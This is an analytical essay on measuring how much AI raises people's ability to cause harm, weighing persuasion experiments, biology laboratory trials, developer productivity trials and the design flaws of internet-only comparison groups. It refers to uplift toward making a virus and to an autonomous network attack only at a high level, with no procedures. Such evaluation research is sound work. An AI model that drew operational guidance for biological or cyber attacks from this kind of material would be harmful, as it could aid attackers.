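Both numbers estimate the effect of replacing a human persuader with AI, and the relevant one depends on whom the AI would replace. A well-funded campaign that could otherwise hire debaters gains 4.6 points per conversation and perhaps saves money. An amateur working alone, who would otherwise write the messages himself, gains 8.2 points. Leaving the ordinary workers out of the experiment would have nearly halved the apparent benefit to him. Nobody in the study used AI to help them persuade, but when AI can do the whole task, the effect of replacing an amateur is also the uplift he gets from handing it over.

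The result of comparing an AI system with experts depends on the rules of the comparison, as much as it does when the system is compared with a fixed standard. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models wrote replies averaging 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. This limit helps explain why AI wins, but an attacker would have no reason to impose it on his own system. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which kept AI-written text out of the human messages but may have slowed people who would otherwise have pasted prepared answers.

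The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to charity. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, so Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective. As before, that ratio is unstable because its denominator is small and uncertain. The confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, which gives ratios from 1.8 to 14 if the AI's effect is held at 21.3 pence. The difference between the two effects is estimated much more precisely, at 14.7 pence with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

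The AI's lead over human persuaders also depends on when it is measured. In a follow-up survey five to ten months after the policy conversations, the lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The same experiment therefore supports different conclusions about winning a vote next week than about changing opinions for years.

### Capability is not uplift

The main objection to all of these replacements is that an attacker has to do more than find a capable system. He must obtain access to it, direct it well enough to get useful output, and act on that output. His chance of success is roughly

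$$P(\text{obtain}) \times P(\text{direct}) \times P(\text{good output}) \times P(\text{act})$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. A test of the system alone measures only the third. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting a model to help and a 40% chance of directing it properly. The model then produces good output 60% of the time, and he has a 10% chance of carrying out its instructions. His overall chance is 1.2%, although a capability test would report 60%.

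There is evidence that each of these steps can fail. Some models refuse dangerous requests. On some task sets, novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues scored well below the best models they could have consulted. In an eight-week laboratory trial, which Hindustan Times also describes, AI gave novices no significant uplift on the core tasks. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Soviet and American cold war weapons programmes, told the newspaper that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

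Persuasion has its own barriers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online platforms' identity checks may keep an AI system from reaching its targets. The system would also have to hold people's attention, and the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes with paid participants. They add that the overall effect on society depends on what other persuasion, if any, AI persuasion displaces.

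Some organisations that build capability tests accept the distinction. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write that SecureBio has been moving from assessing whether a model knows biology towards assessing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

But delegating the task to the AI removes some of the steps. In the 32-step simulation, the model found its own way through the network and carried out the attack, so nobody had to understand or follow its instructions. In the persuasion experiments, the AI held the conversation itself. If the attacker in the invented example could delegate the whole task, his chance of directing the model might rise to 90%, and he would no longer have to act on the output. His overall chance would then be $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 27\%$. The capability test would still overstate his chance, but by a factor of about 2 instead of 50.

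The reply is convincing, within limits, for tasks done entirely on a computer. AISI started its simulation with an attacker who already had access to the network, so the results don't show how often an attacker would get that access. In biology, people can delegate less of the work to an AI system. One of the coding tasks in the novice study was to write instructions for a laboratory robot, but someone would still need to have the robot, supply it with materials and notice when something went wrong. For such work, a test without people leaves out the steps on which novices are most likely to fail.

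An attacker who can delegate the whole job to Mythos Preview could delegate it to an older model instead, so the relevant comparison is between the two models, and his own unaided skill matters little. Researchers can run both on the same simulated network, as AISI did when Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 finished none. The risk ratio is again undefined, but this comparison doesn't require anyone to work without AI.

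## What biology trials with an internet-only group found

Most published biology trials have nevertheless asked some participants to work without AI. Trials differ a good deal in how they keep this internet-only group from using AI, and how well the group represents people without AI depends on the method.

Two studies from 2024 asked participants for written plans and did not test whether anyone could carry them out. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND gave small teams up to seven weeks to plan a hypothetical attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. They found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model scored slightly lower and teams with the other scored slightly higher. The models had their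 safeguards on and refused some requests. For *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, OpenAI assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies used models much weaker than today's.

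### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, an American research non-profit, ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices signed up for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology despite being new to the laboratory.

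Together, the five tasks model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three middle tasks. The researchers gave participants goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

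Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. The 77 people in the assisted group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The 76 people in the internet-only group used study-supplied computers and phones, on which firewalls blocked chatbots and AI answers in search results. The groups worked in separate spaces. Both could read forums, but neither could post questions on them or send messages.

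Within the sessions, this is about as close to a "no AI" condition as researchers can feasibly get. The firewalls didn't apply outside the sessions, so the researchers relied on rules against using AI for help or studying the tasks at home. In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 internet-only participants said they had never used AI during the study, two said they had used it once, and two said occasionally. The other seven provided no data. Excluding the four who reported using AI didn't change any of the conclusions. If the missing seven had also used it, and all eleven had benefited as much as the assisted group, the measured uplift would have been too small by only about a seventh. However, the true number of AI users could be higher, because people may be reluctant to admit breaking a rule.

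The internet-only group is a less faithful stand-in for an attacker, because a real novice can email someone or ask a question on a forum. The trial banned this for both groups, which keeps the comparison fair but probably makes AI look more useful than it would be to someone who could ask other people. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. Its success rates therefore don't estimate how often novices could make a virus on their own.

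Four of the 77 assisted participants completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 internet-only participants.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
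| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where the P-value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Participants with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average over the study period. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (P = 0.025).

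That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and a two-sided test would roughly double the P-value. They also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which made it more likely that one would be significant by chance. Restricting the analysis to people who kept attending loses some of the protection of randomisation, because people decide whether to stay after learning which group they are in. About equal numbers left each group (13 and 12), but they may have left for different reasons.

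### What four successes against five can rule out

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a considerable one. In this trial, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio on the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. A developer could conclude that, for this task and these people, the models were below a threshold of a 15-percentage-point increase, but not that they were below a threshold of 5 points or of a doubling of the success rate.

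The result surprised most experts and forecasters, according to a post by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The predicted difference of 15 points is well outside the interval in the table, but the predicted ratio, $0.27/0.12 = 2.25$, is inside the interval for the ratio. So the trial is strong evidence against the forecast of how many more novices would succeed, but it doesn't refute the forecast that AI would roughly double their success rate. Forecasters were wrong partly because they misjudged how hard the tasks would be with or without AI.

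The same mistake left the trial too small. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, a difference that takes only about 75 people per group to detect. Given the internet-only success rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. By their planning standard, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 350 people per group. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, and four people worked on it full-time for over a year.

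Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. In the model, each participant has an underlying skill level and each task has its own difficulty. AI's effects are treated as similar, but not identical, across tasks, so the results on one task influence the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, if the model and its starting assumptions are right. They estimate a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

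For the core tasks together, the same statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because assisted participants did better at cell culture and virus production, and the model uses those results to adjust the observed ratio, which is unstable because it compares only four people with five. This is reasonable if AI helps with all three core tasks to a similar degree, but assembling DNA may be an exception. The AI models often generated incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for it, and it was the only one of the five tasks on which the assisted group did worse. Because a participant needed all three core tasks to succeed, a step on which AI doesn't help could cancel much of its benefit on the others. Hong and colleagues also decided to do this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the 1.42 is better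 treated as an informed estimate than as confirmation that AI helps.

### Getting further without finishing

Counting only people who finish a task misses partial progress, so Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the final one of assembling DNA, a larger share of the AI-assisted group than of the internet-only group completed it. Hong and colleagues estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped participants get further.

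The results for the 21 steps are not independent, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. If a few more assisted participants started a task and persisted with it, the assisted group could be ahead at most of that task's steps. The results at the registered halfway marks for each task were more mixed. The assisted group did better on three of the four, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and on virus production the groups were almost equal, at 13.0% and 13.2%.

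It is also unclear how much an attacker would gain from getting further. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, in which case a longer trial would show more uplift. But if everybody gets stuck at the same late step, reaching it sooner makes little difference. For example, assisted participants made their first requests for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the others.

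Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and participants with AI rated it above any single AI model. This makes sense for skills such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which are easier to learn from a video than from text. It also means that the internet without AI compares better with AI in a laboratory than in a written test.

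Participants may also have failed to get the most out of the models. Righetti notes in the METR post that a trial's result depends on both what a model can do and how well participants use it, which many people may be slow to learn. In this trial, 40% of the assisted group never uploaded an image, which might have helped them find out what was going wrong. But participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not detectably better at cell culture. Righetti adds that other companies may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He still concludes that the risk from AI in biology at the time was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, which seems right for novices working in a laboratory with mid-2025 models.

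### Why novices gained more at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where it multiplied novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16. Participants could break the internet-only condition much more easily in this study, because it relied mainly on telling them not to use language models. The testing platform recorded every use of the models it offered, but the researchers could not rule out chatbot use elsewhere. They argue that participants had little reason to cheat, because most of those doing the written tasks were on-site staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

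But cheating could not explain the larger uplift, because it would have made the measured uplift too small. The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation. A novice answering a written question needs only a correct answer from the model, but in the laboratory she must also notice what has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and carry out that advice by hand.

Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks and use precise technical terms, whereas a novice whose experiment has failed has to work out what to ask. If this explanation is correct, the 4.16 applies to attackers who need answers to well-posed questions, and the 1.42 is more relevant to a beginner working alone in a lab. Neither number measures AI's uplift in biology as a whole.

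### A pilot with ten people

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos, in which five people used ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five used only the internet. The task took about three days. Three of the five assisted participants completed it on the first attempt, as did one of the five in the internet-only group. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of five assisted participants succeeded, compared with one of the four remaining in the internet-only group.

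With so few people, chance could easily produce such a result. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would be in the assisted group about a quarter of the time. The researchers call their results consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with no uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues give the internet-only total after two attempts as three of five, but one success on the first attempt and one on the second make only two. The assisted total after two attempts was four of five.

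When participants in either group got stuck, a specialist offered guidance, such as help writing another prompt. This let the researchers watch more people attempt the later steps, which is useful in a pilot. But it means the internet-only group represents novices with expert help, which few attackers would have. The guidance could have hidden some of AI's advantage by helping people who would otherwise have failed.

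Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should stop seeking statistical significance in such studies, because people vary too much and samples will be too small. They recommend concentrating on recording in detail where and why people fail. Both recommendations conflict with the larger trial's approach. This is good advice for improving a design or understanding how AI helps, but it is less useful to a developer with a numerical threshold, who needs an estimate of the size of the uplift.

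They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a trial can't detect uplift if most of the comparison group succeeds. If no natural task is hard enough, they suggest adding obstacles such as a time limit, missing materials or mislabelled samples. But tasks that are too hard produce the floor effect. In the Active Site trial, the most informative task was cell culture, which 55% of the group without AI completed, while on the hardest tasks the researchers had only handfuls of successful people to compare. Artificial obstacles can also distort the result. If chatbots are good at spotting mislabelled samples, a trial that includes such samples will find an uplift that an attacker with correctly labelled samples would not get.

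### A developer's trial with trained biologists

Developers have run their own trials to inform release decisions. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial with biologists who had doctorate-level training but no expertise in weapons. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

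The procedures written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview users did significantly better than the internet-only group, but the text doesn't give that group's average. The description of the trial also omits how Anthropic assigned people to groups and how it kept the internet-only group from using AI. The internet-only group had six people, so one unusually good or bad procedure could noticeably shift its average.

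Such small comparisons can mislead. The ten participants in an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the people who later used the newer Opus 4.6. The newer model may have been less helpful for this task, but the difference could also be due to the schedule, since the earlier participants had four days to use their 16 hours instead of three, or to chance, since each group had only ten people.

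Fewer critical failures don't necessarily mean a higher chance of success. The best procedure in the Mythos Preview group had two, so every procedure would have failed as written. Judged by whether anyone produced a workable procedure, the uplift was zero. That standard may be too harsh, since someone with a nearly correct procedure needs less outside help to fix it. But the average number of critical failures is a poor guide to how much less, because one mistake may be trivial to correct while another takes years of experience. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the result would be notable if assisted participants averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and their average was well above that.

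Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times without a human participant. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. The study by Zhang and colleagues also found that people working with a model did no better than the model alone.

The comparison group doesn't match Anthropic's stated baseline either. The card defines uplift relative to "what could be achieved using tools available in 2023", but the internet-only group worked years later. The card's account of the trial doesn't estimate how much newer tools and changed skills helped or hindered that group.

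In a second exercise, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Anthropic describes no comparison group. External experts judged whether each plan was workable and how much the model had contributed to it. They can judge whether a plan is workable by reading it, but to judge the model's contribution they have to guess what the same person would have written without it. They rated no plan as both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Since none of the plans was workable, a comparison group would probably not have changed the conclusion. If a future plan is workable, Anthropic will need to know whether its author could have written it without the model.

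### Novices or experts

All of these trials leave out the people most capable of causing a catastrophe. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, and Anthropic's participants had no expertise in weapons. Researchers disagree about how much this omission matters.

One reason to test novices is that there are so many of them. Lack of skill has kept most people from making biological weapons, and even a small increase in what millions of untrained people can do might add many potential attackers. Zhang and colleagues argue that the number of potential attackers is already growing. On three of the four task sets for which they had expert scores, their novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet, although the experts had less time. OpenAI's definition of High biological capability also refers to novices, so trials with novices are directly relevant to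 whether a model has reached that level.

The case for testing experts is that they may need help with only one or two steps of an attack, while a novice who gets useful advice still lacks most of what an attack requires. A model that can get an expert past a difficult step will therefore probably appear before one that can guide a novice through the whole process. If so, a trial with novices could find no effect from a model that is already dangerous when experts use it. Experts can also ask more precise questions and reject bad answers.

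Anthropic seems increasingly worried about skilled attackers. In the system card for Mythos 5, a later model, it writes that the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

The evidence on whether experts or beginners gain more from AI is thin and contradictory. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific, usable information and saved the expert meaningful time. Several specialists independently concluded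 that the model helps most in areas the user knows least about. One warned that the model may only seem more helpful to beginners, because people can't recognise errors outside their own field.

With the model's help, most of these specialists developed plans that they judged to have only narrow gaps. The biologists without weapons expertise did not. The specialists had no comparison group, and Anthropic acknowledges that experts can find credible routes to catastrophic harm without AI, so this difference doesn't establish that AI is more dangerous in expert hands. The quality of the specialists' plans shows how capable experts with AI are, but not how much of that capability comes from the AI. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the specialists' own ratings of uplift. Those ratings are also limited, because each specialist had to imagine how she would have done without the model.

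Even a perfect pair of trials would not settle whether novices or experts matter more, because that depends on how many people of each kind would attempt an attack and what they could achieve, which no uplift trial measures. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubles everybody's chance of success. If 10 experts try and each one's chance rises from 5% to 10%, AI adds 0.5 expected successes. If 1,000 novices try and each one's chance rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, it adds 0.1, but with 10,000 novices it adds 1. An expert's success might also do far more damage.

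Trials with experts are also harder to run. In the METR post, Righetti explains that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and that the work needs closer oversight because its results could be dangerous. He thinks researchers should start piloting such trials now. He also considers the novice trial informative about other threats, partly because a model's benchmark scores in different fields tend to rise together. This correlation suggests that a model's capabilities in one field indicate its capabilities in another, but it doesn't show that experts and novices benefit equally from them.

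A realistic comparison condition is harder to choose for experts than for novices. A lone amateur plausibly has nobody to ask, so an internet-only group without email or messaging is a fair approximation. A trained scientist usually has colleagues, and a well-funded group can hire the specialists it lacks. The experts who answered questions to provide a baseline for Zhang and colleagues could not use AI or get help from colleagues. An expert trial with the same restrictions would measure how much AI helps a scientist who works alone. That result would probably overstate what AI adds for an attacker who could consult a team, unless he avoided asking anyone for fear of revealing his plans.

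## Whether a group without AI can still be formed

Active Site's novices agreed to join an eight-week trial knowing they might have to work without AI. Experienced software developers were less willing, and in METR's (2026) experiment in late 2025, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Whether researchers can still form a group without AI therefore depends on whom they recruit, what they ask people to do, and for how long. People who agree to work without AI may also use it anyway.

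### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas a patient who doesn't get the drug from the researchers probably can't get it elsewhere.

Participants can also use AI without breaking any rule. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) of METR compared software developers working with and without AI. On the unaided tasks, they banned generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but allowed search engines, some of which use AI. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that people no longer call some older tools AI. A participant who uses such a tool may honestly report using no AI.

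Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without AI and 40% with it, a true gain of 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the comparison group use AI as fully as the assisted group does, that group's success rate is $0.75 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 40 = 25\%$. The measured gain is then only 15 points. Dividing it by the difference in AI use between the groups recovers the true figure:

$$\frac{40 - 25}{1.00 - 0.25} = \frac{15}{0.75} = 20$$

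This works because random assignment puts about the same number of potential rule-breakers in each group. They use AI in both groups, so they add nothing to the difference between the groups. The 15-point difference comes entirely from the other three quarters of participants, who must have gained 20 points on average.

The result therefore describes only people whose AI use depends on their assignment. If AI raised the rule-breakers' success rate by 40 points, the average gain for all participants would be $0.75 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 40 = 25$ points, but the calculation would still give 20. This is a problem for a misuse study because people who use AI despite the rules may resemble attackers more than the other participants do.

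The correction also assumes that nobody uses AI only because the researchers told them not to, and that participants don't pass on what they learn from it. It further assumes that assignment affects success only through AI use, which would be false if people gave up sooner out of disappointment at being in the group without AI. There was little sign of this in the Active Site trial, where Hong and colleagues found that both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration.

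Researchers must also know how many people in the no-AI group used AI and how much it helped them. If the people who broke the rule get only half the benefit, the measured gain is 17.5 points, and dividing by 0.75 gives 23.3, which is higher than the true gain of 20. If they get the full benefit but only 10% of the group admit to using AI, researchers would divide 15 by 0.9 and get 16.7, which is too low.

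Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested removing rule-breakers from the data, or offering an amnesty after the study so that people would admit to using AI. The admissions would be useful, but removing people can introduce a new error. Suppose a quarter of the people in each group are more determined than the rest, and that those in the comparison group break the rule against using AI. Without AI, the determined people would succeed 32% of the time and the others 16%, and AI adds 20 percentage points for everyone. Removing the rule-breakers leaves the comparison group with a success rate of 16%. The assisted group still includes equally determined people, since nothing identifies them there, so its rate is 40%. The measured gain is then 24 points instead of 20.

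Contamination also makes the estimate less precise. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the measured 15 points is about 13 points, and dividing by 0.75 widens it to 17. If 90% of the comparison group used AI, the corrected estimate would be 20 points with a margin of error of 135 points.

If everyone in the trial sees AI-written answers in search results, the groups don't differ in whether they use AI, so there is no difference to divide the measured effect by. The trial can still measure what a chatbot adds to AI-assisted search, but that result can't be converted into the effect of AI compared with no AI.

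### Developers who would not work without AI

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. Every developer therefore worked under both conditions, and the trial compared tasks instead of people.

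The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Of the 246 tasks, those on which they could use AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

At least one of the developers did not find working without AI much of a hardship. He wrote on domenic.me that he did 19 tasks for the trial on weekends that spring, 10 of them without AI. His employer, Google, barred him from using most outside AI coding tools in his day job, so he was used to working without them. For the unaided tasks, he started the screen recording and coded without distractions on a project he knew well. He found that AI made repetitive work more fun but doubted that it sped the work up.

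METR started the second trial in August 2025, when coding agents that carry out whole tasks were spreading among developers. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. For those 10, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

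METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to take part, and others were selective about the tasks they submitted. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest to do by hand, the remaining data would make working without AI look faster than it was.

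An invented example shows what withholding tasks can do. Suppose developers have 100 tasks, all counting equally. AI would save 20% of the time on 60 of them and 70% on the other 40, so the average saving is

$$\frac{60 \times 20 + 40 \times 70}{100} = 40\%$$

If the developers withhold 20 of the tasks on which AI would save 70%, the trial measures

$$\frac{60 \times 20 + 20 \times 70}{80} = 32.5\%$$

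Random assignment can't fix this, because the withheld tasks are never randomized. A larger trial would only estimate the 32.5% more precisely. To recover the 40%, researchers would have to know how many tasks were missing and how much time AI would have saved on them. If they knew that 20 were missing, but knew only that AI would have saved 0% to 90% of the time spent on those, the true average could be anywhere from 26% to 44%.

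METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the time that AI saves these developers. That is right if developers withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most. But developers chose which tasks to withhold by how much they expected AI to help, and in the first trial developers expected AI to save time when it slowed them down. If AI would have saved only 10% of the time on the 20 withheld tasks, the true average would be 28%, and the trial's estimate of 32.5% would be too high.

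There is some evidence that the developers' expectations were informative. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall. It saved 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD didn't calculate the uncertainty in these figures, and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. TFD also made a rough allowance for missing tasks and developers, and estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half were missing and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the biggest gainers. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large saving, and pointed out that no such exercise can truly correct for missing data.

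Lower pay may also have caused some of the refusals. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. A developer who would give up a weekend for $150 an hour might not do so for $50, with or without AI. Lower pay could also lead people to hold back particular tasks, but only if they already expected those tasks to be much more tedious without AI. METR concluded from its surveys and interviews that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut probably contributed. Because pay and expectations both changed between the two trials, the results can't show how much each contributed. METR could measure the effect of pay by randomly assigning developers different rates.

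Higher pay would make an already costly method more expensive. In a footnote to a later survey, METR (2026) warns that trials may cost more as the extra effort of working without AI increases. At $150 an hour, a task costs $300 if it takes 2 hours with AI and $3,000 if it takes 20 hours without it.

### What METR tried instead

METR listed six ways to continue. Researchers could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, or give every developer the same fixed task. They could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would make it harder to withhold individual tasks. But METR expects more developers to refuse to take part under that design, and it would be worse at detecting an effect. The other three options are to observe how developers use AI, survey them about it, and test AI agents on their own, none of which requires anybody to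 work without AI.

METR has since concentrated on research that doesn't need a group working without AI. Its *Notes*, which lists less formal research updates up to November 2026, includes no new trial with developers.

In one of these projects, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In place of an unaided group, the study used a language model, which read summaries of the transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Depending on the person, AI appeared to make the work about 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. It had only 34 human estimates to check the model against, and the model usually predicted longer times than people did.

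Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asking them to make the comparison themselves. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. In the first trial, developers had overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, possibly because they knew about that result.

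According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR also estimated how much people and AI agents must spend to achieve the same improvement in a public contest to train a language model quickly. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, an uncertain figure based on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates. Agents were cheaper only on budgets below a limit, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. This comparison shows when an agent could replace a person, but not how much the agent would help that person.

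In November 2026, METR published a comparison of Anthropic's AI research before and after October 2025, which did not require anyone to stop using AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The comparison relies on an assumption about how fast the models would have improved without AI. METR acknowledged that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

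These substitutes would be harder to use in studies of misuse. Researchers don't have thousands of transcripts from attackers, and attackers won't fill in questionnaires. A before-and-after comparison of novices' laboratory skills would need measurements from before AI, and the lack of these also makes a fixed-date baseline hard to apply.

### What carries over to hazardous tasks

The best-documented problem in METR's second trial was that developers withheld tasks. This shouldn't arise in a misuse study where the researchers give everyone the same fixed task. METR's developers chose which of their own tasks to submit, and a task that took ten times as long without AI used up time they could have spent on the rest of their project. A novice who has to keep cells alive in a laboratory can't substitute an easier job. She is paid for her time and loses little if the work goes slowly. She has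 also never done the job with AI, so she isn't used to a faster way of doing it.

People can still refuse to take part. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who would not accept random assignment, and someone who can't imagine learning a new skill without a chatbot may never apply. If such people would benefit most from AI, a trial without them underestimates the uplift for the wider population. Researchers can at least count the people who decline after learning of the random assignment, and ask them why.

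Skilled participants are likely to refuse more often. Security specialists resemble METR's developers, since much of their work is reading and writing code, and many probably use AI for it every day. A trial that asked them to attack a practice network without AI would take away tools they rely on. A fixed task would stop them from choosing only the parts that suit unaided work, but it wouldn't persuade them to join. Trained biologists are probably in between, because they can use AI for reading and planning but still do much of their laboratory work by hand.

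The people who refuse to take part may also be the ones a developer should worry about most. Someone who has organized all her work around AI probably gets more from it than a colleague who is happy to do without it. If only the colleague takes part, the trial will miss the most capable users and could make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

In METR's study, 30% to 50% of the open-source developers, who were paid $50 an hour, held back tasks. However, those percentages are weak evidence of how many biologists would decline a two-day study, or of how much the refusals would bias the result.

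### People and tasks that AI has changed

A participant who follows every rule may still have lost some of her ability to work without AI. Suppose she would have had a 20% chance of completing a task if chatbots had never existed. After years of relying on them, she has a 12% chance without them and a 30% chance with them. A trial with people like her would measure an uplift of 18 percentage points, which is how much her chance of success would fall if she lost access to AI today. But AI has raised her chance by only 10 points compared with never having had it.

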